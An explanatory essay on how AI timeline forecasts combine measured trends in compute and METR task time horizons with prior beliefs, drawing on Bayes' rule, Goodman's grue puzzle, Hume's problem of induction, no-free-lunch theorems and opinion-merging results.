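# Where the prior probabilities in AI timeline forecasts come from, and whether trend extrapolation can supply them

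## What an AI timeline forecast is made of

An AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which artificial intelligence reaches a specified milestone. It gives some probability that the milestone is reached by 2030, a higher one by 2040, and usually a remainder for "later or never". Governments, research funders and AI companies consult these forecasts when deciding how soon to prepare for very capable systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, describes four main ways of making them: surveys of experts, crowd forecasts and prediction markets, models based on computing power, and the extrapolation of measured trends.

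Computing power and measured ability have both grown fast and fairly regularly for years, which makes extrapolation attractive. But a chart of past growth contains no probabilities, so forecasters need a further step to reach a statement such as "50% by 2035". They disagree about whether that step requires only the trend or also beliefs they held before they looked at it.

### The milestones

Much of the literature concerns *transformative AI*. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined this as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could qualify without matching people at everything, for example by automating scientific research and so hastening some other world-changing technology. Readers tended to underestimate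 the size of the change Karnofsky meant, so his colleague Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*. On those measures, the change after the Industrial Revolution was much larger than anything that accompanied the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is defined by what AI can do rather than by its effects. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, another Open Philanthropy report, defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. Sarma and colleagues use a looser standard, the ability to do most economically valuable work at human level or better. They also distinguish when a capability first exists from when people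 widely use it and when society measurably changes. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on work until 2045 could therefore both be right.

### Compute and effective compute

Forecasters usually extrapolate from *compute*, the amount of calculation used to train an AI system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetical step such as a multiplication. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Growth this fast is easier to express in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and fivefold growth is about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

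Developers also learn to get more out of each operation, and *effective compute* accounts for this. It equals training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. If better algorithms and data let a developer reach a given performance with a tenth of the compute, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP relative to the older methods.

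Estimates of how fast effective compute grows vary considerably. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on a well-known forecast, cites 10.7-fold a year, the product of 3.6 times more compute and 3.0 times more efficiency. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives more than tenfold a year for pretraining alone, the phase in which a language model learns from a large body of text. The best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is that efficiency by itself grows tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Combined with fivefold growth in compute, that interval implies that effective compute grows between ten and 250 times a year. The round figure of tenfold a year for effective compute is therefore towards the cautious end of these estimates.

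### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a probability. Take a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E. The *prior*, P(H), is the probability of H before anyone takes E into account. The *likelihood*, P(E | H), is how probable E would be if H were true. The *posterior*, P(H | E), is the probability of H afterwards:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The denominator is the overall probability of the evidence, summed over all the hypotheses being considered. Dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

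Davidson illustrates Bayes' rule with two rival accounts of how the chance of AGI builds up over time. The evidence is that nobody had built AGI by 2020, which had a probability of 50% under the first account and 25% under the second. A forecaster who starts with half of her belief on each account multiplies 0.5 by each probability to get 0.25 and 0.125, then divides each result by their sum, 0.375. She now gives the first account 67% and the second 33%. A colleague who started with 10% on the first account ends at 18% (0.05 divided by 0.275). Both have doubled their odds on the first account, but they still disagree because they started with different priors.

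A prior is a belief held before considering some particular evidence. Davidson set aside evidence about how close the field had come to AGI, so that others could use it to update his distribution. He notes that the distribution is technically also a posterior, since it already accounts for the failure to build AGI by the end of 2020. In the argument about timelines, the relevant prior is what a forecaster believes before considering the trend data.

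### Growth towards a threshold

Forecasters cannot plot "transformativeness" year by year and extrapolate it to a date. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky suggests finding an underlying quantity that rises regularly and arguing that transformative AI becomes likely once it passes a certain level. He compares this to heating water, which shows no bubbles as it warms from 70° to 150° Fahrenheit but will boil at 212°. The analogy makes forecasting look easier than it is, because physicists know the boiling point of water, while nobody has yet observed the equivalent for AI.

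Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a survey of forecasts, divides the work into the same two estimates: how much compute would be enough, and how long developers will take to get it. In symbols, let C(t) be effective compute, or some measure of capability, at time t, and let C* be the threshold. Arrival is the first time that C(t) reaches C*. The forecaster is unsure of both, and so spreads probability over both:

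P(arrival by t) = Σ P(C* = c) × P(C(t) has reached c), summed over all candidate thresholds c

The probability that growth will have reached the true threshold by time t is a sum over the candidate thresholds. Each term is the probability that a candidate c is the true threshold, multiplied by the probability that growth will have reached c by t. This multiplication assumes that the two uncertainties are independent. If a high threshold would itself make slow growth more likely, say by discouraging investors, the second probability has to be conditional on c being the true threshold.

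Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report used this method, with thresholds based on biology. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* does the calculation by simulation. Each run randomly draws a compute requirement and paths for spending, hardware and algorithms. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of runs in which effective compute exceeds the requirement. With the published settings, that probability is 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. Some settings are based on measurements, such as the past growth of spending on training. Others come from internal polls at Epoch AI, including one on how much text a judge would have to read before reliably telling an AI's work from a human expert's. The answer to that poll is a direct input to the compute requirement.

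### A toy case

Suppose that effective compute grows exactly tenfold a year from the end of 2026, and that the threshold lies 2, 5 or 8 orders of magnitude above its level at that date, each with a probability of one third. The number of years until compute reaches a threshold is the distance in orders of magnitude divided by the yearly growth, which here is one order of magnitude. Compute therefore crosses the three candidate thresholds at the end of 2028, 2031 and 2034, and the probability of arrival rises to 1/3, 2/3 and 1 at those dates. The table shows this case and four variations. The median is the year in which the probability first reaches 50%.

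| Weights on 2, 5 and 8 orders of magnitude | Growth per year | By end of 2028 | By end of 2031 | By end of 2034 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10× | 33% | 67% | 100% | 2031 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 10× | 60% | 90% | 100% | 2028 |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 10× | 10% | 40% | 100% | 2034 |
| Equal | 3.6× | 0% | 33% | 33% | 2035 |
| Equal | 10× or 3.6×, equally likely | 17% | 50% | 67% | 2031 |

Changing the weights shifts probability among the three possible dates but doesn't change the dates. The forecasters in the second and third rows accept exactly the same trend, yet their medians are six years apart.

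Changing the growth rate changes the crossing dates themselves. The slower rate in the table is 3.6-fold a year, which *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes to Cotra's forecast and a later update of it. At that rate, equal to 0.56 orders of magnitude a year, the crossings come in 2030, 2035 and 2041. Every wait is about 1.8 times as long as at the faster rate, which delays the nearest crossing by less than two years and the farthest by more than six.

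In the last row, the forecaster is uncertain about both the growth rate and the threshold. The probability that compute has crossed each threshold by the end of 2031 is 1 for the nearest, ½ for the middle one and 0 for the farthest. Weighting these equally gives 50%.

Full-sized models are just as sensitive to their inputs. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reran Epoch AI's model, replacing its figures for algorithmic progress and investment with figures from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest. The compute requirement stayed the same. The median date for transformative AI was 2036 with Epoch AI's inputs at the time, 2052 with inputs from the tournament's experts, and 2065 with inputs from its superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records on short-range questions.

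### Three claims about trends and priors

The claim that trends can supply a timeline could mean any of three things. The strongest version is that trend data alone determine the distribution. This is nearly true for some questions. Karnofsky calls projecting a long-running trend one of the better ways to make a forecast, and his example is the date when world population will reach ten billion. The threshold is given in that question, and demographers measure the quantity they are forecasting. For AI, past measurements help estimate how fast C(t) changes, but all we can infer from them about C* is that it lies above the present level, since transformative AI has not arrived.

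That is still information, and Epoch AI adjusted its compute requirement because training runs of around 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI. In the toy case, if compute passes the nearest threshold at the end of 2028 and transformative AI does not arrive, a forecaster who began with equal weights now has 50% on each of the other two thresholds. One who began with 60%, 30% and 10% has 75% and 25%, and one who began with 10%, 30% and 60% has 33% and 67%. All three forecasters have ruled out the nearest threshold, but the ratio between their weights on the other two is the same as at the start, and they did not get that ratio from the trend.

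A more modest claim is that trends only update a prior that comes from elsewhere. Davidson imagines someone who goes into isolation in 1956 and receives only annual figures on the researchers and compute going into AI, plus the news that AGI does not yet exist. He asks what probability of AGI by a given year this person could reasonably assign in 2021, and he chooses the inputs by common sense and by comparison with other technologies. Measurements of what AI systems can do would then update that probability through their likelihoods. On this account, trends can change a forecast a great deal but cannot produce one alone, because Bayes' rule requires a prior.

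A forecaster can also look for the prior in the record of many other trends. If steady growth in other technologies has usually lasted another decade, the forecaster can start from that frequency instead of a hunch. Sarma and colleagues observe that extrapolation has done reasonably well in neighbouring fields, and cite Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. They also warn that the method assumes continuity and cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. A good record elsewhere would support one factor in the formula, the probability that C(t) has reached c, but would not favour any particular c. Someone certain of tenfold growth would still have to choose among the first three rows of the table.

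A prior can also be built into the choice of model without being noticed. The toy case assigns zero probability to a threshold 12 orders of magnitude away, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Estimates of past growth also depend on modelling choices. In Epoch AI's newsletter, a writer for the newsletter recalls an earlier paper of his that estimated efficiency growth by assuming that all labs had equally good software at any given moment. A critic argued that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

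Forecasters also choose the shape of the curve. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis of measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, fitted four kinds of curve. They matched the past data about equally well but forecast different dates. Its author wrote that the choice between them depends mainly on one's priors.

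## Why a trend does not determine its own continuation

Longer measurements of AI task lengths may eventually separate the four curves in that reanalysis. A general argument suggests that a forecaster would still have to bring in a belief from elsewhere:

1. Any finite set of measurements fits many curves, and these part ways after the last measurement.
2. The milestone is usually not a point on the axis that anyone has measured.
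3. The process that produced the trend may change.
4. So a probability for a date rests on something that the measurements do not contain.

The parts of this argument are older than AI forecasting. They come from David Hume's eighteenth-century work on induction, a puzzle Nelson Goodman published in 1955, and a family of machine learning theorems from the 1990s.

### Many curves through the same points

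The American philosopher Goodman invented the word "grue". Chow, in *Goodman's original definition of grue*, quotes his definition: it applies to "all things examined before t just in case they are green", and to everything else just in case it is blue. Let t be midnight tonight. Every emerald examined so far was green, so every one was also grue. The record therefore supports "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as it supports "all emeralds are green". Yet if the first emerald examined tomorrow is grue, it is blue. As Chow points out, no stone has to change colour for this to happen. Gemologists would have examined all the green emeralds before midnight.

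Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words the speaker starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not a good reason to dismiss it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains this using a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not so examined and bleen".

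The same thing can happen with a growth curve. Measure effective compute in units of today's level, and suppose that it has grown tenfold a year. One curve through the data is f(t) = 10^t, where t is now the number of years from today. Another is

g(t) = 10^t / (1 + 10^t / 1000)

This is a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off, here at 1,000 times today's level.

| Years from now | Exponential | Logistic |
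|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 100 | 91 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 909 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 990 |

Today the curves differ by a tenth of one per cent, and at every earlier date they were closer. Nobody can estimate effective compute precisely enough to tell them apart. But in the previous section's toy case, where the threshold lies 2, 5 or 8 orders of magnitude away, the logistic curve crosses the nearest threshold about two and a half weeks later than the exponential and never reaches the other two. A forecaster who weights the three thresholds equally would be certain of arrival by the end of 2034 on the exponential curve, but would never give it a probability above one third on the logistic curve.

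Extending the straight line doesn't settle the matter either. Exponential growth is straight on a logarithmic axis. If the vertical axis instead shows the logarithm of g/(1000 − g), the logistic curve is straight, and the exponential bends upwards and leaves the top of the chart within three years. Which curve counts as "more of the same" depends on the choice of axis, much as it depends on the choice of vocabulary in the emerald case.

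Goodman's own solution was that we rightly prefer words with a longer history of use in predictions, which he called better *entrenched*. People have made many predictions about green things and none, outside philosophy, about grue ones. This rules out contrived curves, such as one that is exponential until midnight and flat afterwards. It helps less in choosing between an exponential and a logistic curve, since scientists have been fitting both for generations. When two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence and neither has better-entrenched terms, Goodman's definitions justify neither.

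### A milestone that nobody has observed

Hume thought that we learn about causes by seeing one thing regularly follow another. People expect gunpowder to explode because it has exploded before. Nobody has yet seen transformative AI follow from any level of effective compute, so even a forecaster who fully trusts induction has no past instance to extrapolate from.

Some forecasts avoid this difficulty because they predict when a quantity that researchers already measure will reach a given value, such as 10²⁸ FLOP for a training run or one month for a time horizon. A one-month time horizon means that an AI completes tasks of that length with a stated success rate. The difficulty returns when someone argues that a one-month time horizon amounts to AGI, because the measurements don't establish that link.

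### A process that may change

Even a forecaster who knew both the threshold and the curve that growth had followed so far would still have to assume that growth will continue in the same way. Such inferences assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* calls the Uniformity Principle. Hume used a dilemma to argue that no reasoning can establish this principle.

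Pure reasoning can prove a claim only if denying it leads to a contradiction. Effective compute could grow tenfold a year until 2027 and then stop growing without any contradiction, so pure reasoning cannot prove that the trend will continue. An argument from experience, such as that extrapolation has usually worked, supports the next extrapolation only if past patterns will continue, which is what the argument was meant to show.

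Later philosophers have doubted that all inductive inferences rely on one general principle. Henderson gives the example of someone who has been under 40 on every birthday so far, which is no reason to expect to be under 40 on the next one. The future resembles the past in some respects and not in others, and we need background knowledge to tell which. The philosophers of science Norton and Okasha therefore hold that each inductive inference relies on its own factual assumption. Someone extrapolating compute, for example, might assume that investors will keep paying for larger training runs. Other evidence can support that assumption, but only with the help of further assumptions, so the justification becomes a regress instead of the circle Hume described.

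This is an improvement for a forecaster, who can look into investors' finances, whereas it is hard to know how to start investigating the uniformity of nature. However, the forecaster cannot infer a belief about investors from a series of past training runs.

### No method without a bias

The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s, bear on whether a sufficiently clever method could extract a forecast from the data alone. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with a bowl of oatmeal. Each morning an algorithm predicts whether that day's bowl will be tasty, using only the record of earlier mornings. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible algorithms. Every algorithm makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three,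 and three mistakes in the last. Across all eight histories, "expect whatever happened yesterday" therefore does no better than "expect the opposite". If the histories are equally likely, every algorithm is wrong half the time on average.

Wolpert took such results to mean that all learning algorithms are equivalent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald disagree, because giving every history the same probability is far from neutral. Under that assumption, the third bowl is as likely to be bad as good even after two tasty ones, so the past carries no information about the future and learning is impossible from the start. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) also objects that the theorems assume so little structure that we can learn nothing about unseen cases from the ones we have seen. A trend forecaster has no reason to accept that assumption, so the theorems don't show that extrapolation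 is as bad as guessing.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the more modest lesson that no method working from data alone can succeed everywhere. Each method has an *inductive bias*, which makes it do well in some possible worlds and badly in others. Extending a trend line, for example, does well in worlds where trends continue. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) similarly concludes that scientists' preference for cross-validation (testing a model on data held back from its training) must correspond to a bias towards some prior over the functions they are trying to learn.

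### Whether more data would wash the priors out

Someone could accept all this and reply that priors soon stop mattering, because people who keep seeing the same evidence end up agreeing. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the classic theorem of this kind in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the theorem, sets it out as follows. Two people assign probabilities P and Q to everything that an endless stream of observations might contain. After n shared observations, x₁ to xₙ, their disagreement is the largest gap between their probabilities for any event A:

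dₙ = max over A of |P(A | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(A | x₁, …, xₙ)|

Suppose that every event with zero probability under P also has zero probability under Q, a condition called *absolute continuity*. Then, with probability 1 under Q, dₙ approaches zero as n grows.

QuantEcon simulates two people watching the same coin. One initially gives heads a probability of 11% and the other 89%. After 600 flips, their probabilities for the next flip are about one percentage point apart. Their largest disagreement about the whole future sequence shrinks more slowly, from 0.99 to 0.23.

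The theorem's conditions are stricter than they look. If one person is certain that the coin lands heads 30% of the time and the other is certain of 75%, no number of flips will reconcile them. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging, as well as sufficient. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, argue that rationality does not require absolute continuity, which already assumes a good deal of agreement. The "probability 1" is also Q's own probability, so it shows that this person is sure of eventual agreement but does not guarantee it. The theorem also concerns an infinite stream of evidence and sets no date by which opinions must be close.

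Finite evidence can even make rational people disagree more. Nielsen and Stewart imagine two people who give some claim G probabilities of 10% and 90%. Both regard a certain coin as fair and unconnected with G, so both give 50% to the proposition that either the coin lands heads and G is true, or it lands tails and G is false. Once they see the coin land heads, the proposition is true only if G is, so one person gives it 10% and the other 90%.

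Even when forecasters meet the condition of absolute continuity, the theorem may give them little help with a single future event. Two forecasters in the toy case accept the same growth but weight the thresholds differently. One gives the near, middle and far thresholds 60%, 30% and 10%, and the other reverses those weights. Neither rules out anything that the other allows. Their largest disagreement is a difference of 0.5 in the probability that transformative AI will arrive at the end of 2028. New compute figures before then don't reduce it, because both forecasters expect the same figures whichever threshold is the true one. If compute crosses the nearest threshold and transformative AI doesn't arrive, their largest disagreement falls only to 0.42. It reaches zero when transformative AI arrives, or at the end of 2031 if compute has by then passed two thresholds without producing it, leaving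 only one.

The two forecasters' probabilities will converge, as the theorem implies, but too late to help anyone who wanted a forecast. The coin watchers could learn from 600 flips of the same coin, but transformative AI arrives for the first time only once. Measurements of what AI systems can do might bring the forecasters together earlier, but only if they agreed on how probable each measurement is under each threshold. The compute trend doesn't supply those probabilities either.

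### Giving simple curves more weight

A natural reply to Goodman is that simpler hypotheses deserve more weight. Ray Solomonoff gave this idea a precise form in 1964. Imagine feeding a universal computer, one that can run any program, with a program written by coin flips. The prior probability of a sequence x is the chance that the computer's output begins with x. *Algorithmic Information Theory* gives the formula:

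M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

Each additional bit in a program halves the program's weight. If an instruction to stop growing at some arbitrary date takes 20 extra bits, the curve with that instruction starts with about a millionth of the weight of the curve without it. This seems a good answer to the growth-curve version of the "grue" problem.

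It is still a prior, however, and not a unique one. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that program length depends on the choice of universal computer, so different computers give different priors and predictions. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) notes that enough data will override this choice. But that guarantee holds only in the long run, so, like Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, it does not help with a single unobserved event.

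No one can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly, either. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, traces this limit to an argument by Hilary Putnam. For any computable method of predicting a sequence of zeros and ones, a computer can generate a sequence by choosing, at every step, a digit to which the method gives a probability of at most 50%. The method never learns to predict this sequence, so any method that a forecaster could run will miss some computable pattern. Sterkenburg adds that restricting attention to computable patterns is already an assumption about the world.

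Some defenders of simplicity acknowledge that their arguments rest on assumptions. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) holds that inductive learning can be proved to work, given a preference for simple theories and a general bias towards structured environments. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* says that a preference for low complexity is enough for learning when the data have low complexity. The data alone cannot justify these assumptions.

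In practice, forecasters are more likely to use *information criteria*, which score a curve by how well it fits and subtract a penalty for each adjustable parameter. The logistic has one more parameter than the exponential, its ceiling. Suppose the two fit 20 data points equally well, and a forecaster converts the difference in scores into odds in the standard way. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) then gives the exponential 73%, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) gives it 82%. That leaves 27% or 18% for the logistic, which might never reach the threshold. A preference for simplicity makes very contrived curves extremely improbable, but it only slightly shifts the odds between ordinary ones. The forecaster also has to choose between AIC and BIC on grounds other than the data.

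### The burden of proof

Another reply is that continuation is the default, and that anyone who doubts it has to say why. One participant argued this in a 2025 forum dispute about a paper on AI task lengths by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The participant expected AI to speed up AI research, so that the trend would bend upwards. A sceptic found this subtly circular, because it only works for someone who already believes that the present style of research leads to AGI. The participant answered that this style of research had, in about five years, turned machines that could not talk into machines that converse and write programs, so without further evidence people should expect more of the same.

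The sceptic replied that progress had been slowing for a couple of years, and that if *this* trend continued, progress would stall. It has not stalled since. But both were extrapolating, the sceptic from a perceived change in AI's speed of progress and the defender of continuation, who was not predicting a straight line, from the level AI had reached. The rule "expect the trend to continue" could not settle their dispute, because they disagreed about which trend it applied to.

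Expecting a trend to continue by default still has some merit. The philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that proportioning belief to the evidence is what "being reasonable" means, so it makes little sense to ask for further justification. A long and steady trend is evidence, and someone who predicts a sudden halt without giving a reason relies on a belief from outside the data just as much as someone who extends the trend. Yet Strawson also allowed, as Henderson notes, that whether induction will keep succeeding is a contingent, factual matter. Deciding who bears the burden of proof does not establish whether the chance of another five years of growth is 60% or 95%, and a timeline forecast needs that number.

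### Whether the argument proves too much

Astronomers who predict an eclipse in 2090 also assume, without proof, that nature will carry on as before. Relying on this assumption cannot be enough to discredit AI timelines, because it would also discredit eclipse tables, which would be absurd. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought some principles are so basic that they need no supporting argument, and called them the "hinges" on which enquiry turns. Wesley Salmon objected that admitting such postulates makes scientific method a matter of faith.

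Forecasters don't need to resolve that dispute. The argument about trends is that extrapolating them requires an assumption, and an assumption can be reasonable. Colin Howson compares Bayesian reasoning to logic, which takes us soundly from premises to conclusions but does not provide the premises. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make a similar point about learning algorithms. Many standard ones take data and a model that the user has chosen, and we can fairly expect them to do as well as possible relative to that model. The result of a timeline calculation can likewise be justified relative to a chosen curve and set of weights on thresholds, and critics can then argue about those choices.

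AI timelines rely on more disputed assumptions than eclipse forecasts do. People have watched eclipses for thousands of years, and astronomers calculate their dates from positions they measure directly. Beyond the laws of motion, an eclipse forecast needs little more than the assumption that those laws will still hold in 2090, which almost everyone accepts. A timeline needs that assumption too, along with beliefs about ceilings, investors and thresholds on which informed people disagree.

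So some outside assumption is unavoidable, but it may be weak enough for most people to accept. In the toy case, suppose forecasters agree on tenfold growth and the three candidate thresholds, but beyond that agree only that each threshold has at least a 10% probability. The probability of arrival by the end of 2031 must then lie between 20% and 90%. This rules out treating arrival by then as nearly certain or negligible, and nobody has to defend exact weights. Narrowing the range to a single figure, such as 60%, requires a stronger belief about the threshold.

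## The shape of the curve

The forecasters in the toy case agreed that effective compute grows tenfold a year, but people who extrapolate measured ability often disagree about how that ability will grow. Much of their argument is about whether the points on one chart, METR's plot of AI time horizons against release dates, will continue in a straight line, bend upwards or level off.

### How METR computes a time horizon

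METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR times skilled professionals as they attempt the tasks and uses the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts as each task's length. Where it has no reliable times, experts estimate the length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon describes how long a task takes people, and that AIs are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete.

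Each AI attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a curve that gives the AI's chance of success for each length of task. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, writes it as

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of the task, and METR estimates h and β separately for each AI. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

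Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is close to METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in early 2026. The 80% horizon is then about 1.2 hours, a tenth of the 50% horizon. The curve also gives the AI a 20% chance of completing a 120-hour task, although METR has no tasks that long to check this against.

METR calculates error bars with a *hierarchical bootstrap*. It draws a random sample of task families (groups of similar tasks), then of tasks within them, then of attempts at those tasks, and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

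Only then does METR bring in release dates. It plots the logarithm of h against the date of each leading model and fits a straight line:

log₂ h = a + b × release date

An increase of one on the left is one doubling of the horizon, so the doubling time is 1/b. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that the first step does not use release dates, so nothing in it forces the points into a line. The exponential pattern in the past data is therefore a finding, but choosing a straight line in the second step adds the assumption that the pattern will continue.

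### The latest measurements

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the calculation with more tasks, including 31 that take people at least eight hours, up from 14. The table gives the doubling time in days, with 95% intervals where METR published them.

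| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The revised figure for the whole period uses the old estimates for the three earliest models, which METR did not retest. Doubling times get shorter down each column, which could mean either that the curve is bending upwards or that growth sped up once, around 2024, and has been exponential at the faster rate since. Changing the tasks alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, and METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

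Estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. In that January release, GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes (interval 117 to 480) and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes (interval 170 to 729). For Opus 4.6, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twice the length of METR's longest task. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, David Rein of METR stressed how noisy the recent results are.

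The best models now succeed at most of the long tasks, so METR has few failures to help locate the point where success drops to half. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian say that was the last point on the chart. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

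### Four curves through the same results

The reanalysis that fitted four kinds of curve to these data, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, is by Jonas Moss. It uses *item response theory*, which educational testers developed to compare students when some exam questions are harder than others. In the standard version,

P(success) = σ(a × (θ − b))

where θ is the ability of the AI, b is the difficulty of the task, and a measures how sharply the task separates strong AIs from weak ones. METR's own curve gives every task of the same length the same chance of success. Moss instead lets difficulty rise on average with the logarithm of human time, plus a random amount for each task, because two tasks that both take people an hour can be very unequal for an AI.

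Moss also estimates everything together, including how ability changes with release date. If ability rises in a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially, because difficulty depends on the logarithm of time. Moss tried three other shapes: a *quadratic*, which makes growth superexponential; a *power law*, which can bend upward or downward; and a *saturating* curve, which is S-shaped and has a ceiling. The table shows when the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years under each, with 95% credible intervals. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have associated the 125-year horizon with largely automated programming.

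| Ability over time | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss scored each of the four curves by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to results left out of the fitting. The scores were within about six points of one another, and the curves' calibration was nearly identical.

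Each interval in the table is conditional on its curve being right, so a forecaster who wants a single distribution has to weight the curves. With equal weights, the probability that the horizon ever reaches 125 years can't be much above 75%, because the saturating curve almost never gets there. If that curve has a weight of only 5%, the probability can be as high as 95%.

Moss also fitted a fifth curve, on which ability becomes infinite at some finite date, and treated that date as unknown. The posterior for the date hardly differed from the prior, because the observed results were about equally probable whichever date was the true one. A forecaster could still publish that posterior as a distribution over dates for a singularity, with a median and an interval, and a reader might suppose that it came from the data when it came mostly from the forecaster's prior.

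The measurements do provide some evidence about shape, however. The power law could have bent downwards, but Moss found no support for growth that is slower than exponential throughout. The saturating curve remains possible because an S-curve can rise steeply for a long time before it flattens.

### Caveats and METR's replies

Moss warns that the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats each task's human time as exactly known, when it may come from two or three people or from an estimate. Moss also didn't test how sensitive the results are to the priors on the model's parameters, but doesn't expect them to matter greatly with this much data. The quadratic is the easiest superexponential curve to write down, but it has no special theoretical support.

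A second claim in the reanalysis proved more contentious than the one about curves. Moss argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because they in effect applied to tasks of typical difficulty for their length. Hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it, so an AI that would succeed 80% of the time on a one-hour task of typical difficulty will succeed less often on one chosen at random.

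Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR's method is closer to the average over random tasks, since the logistic curve is fitted to all the tasks of each length, hard and easy. For one recent model, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's two definitions gave about 110 minutes for the typical task and 5 minutes for the random one. Moss accepted that it had been wrong to describe METR's approach as "typical". Barry had also built a Bayesian model, and its 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's were so short because the analysis mixed timed tasks with estimated ones, which made tasks of equal length look more varied than they are.

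That dispute affects the dates less than the choice of curve does. Switching from typical to random tasks moves the projected date of a 125-year time horizon at 80% success by 10 months on the quadratic curve and 20 months on the linear one. Switching from the quadratic to the linear curve moves it by almost three years for typical tasks and more than three and a half years for random ones.

Kwa also objected that Moss had used only METR's newer data, when METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019. Kwa guessed that over the whole period the best fits would be the straight line and a power law with a slight upward bend. Moss refitted the curves to all the data, and their scores were now within about three points of one another, so the longer record did not show which curve fit best. The full data also had a kink, at about the point where the newer data begin, that no single smooth curve followed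 well. Moss thought a line with one break might look better but did not try fitting one.

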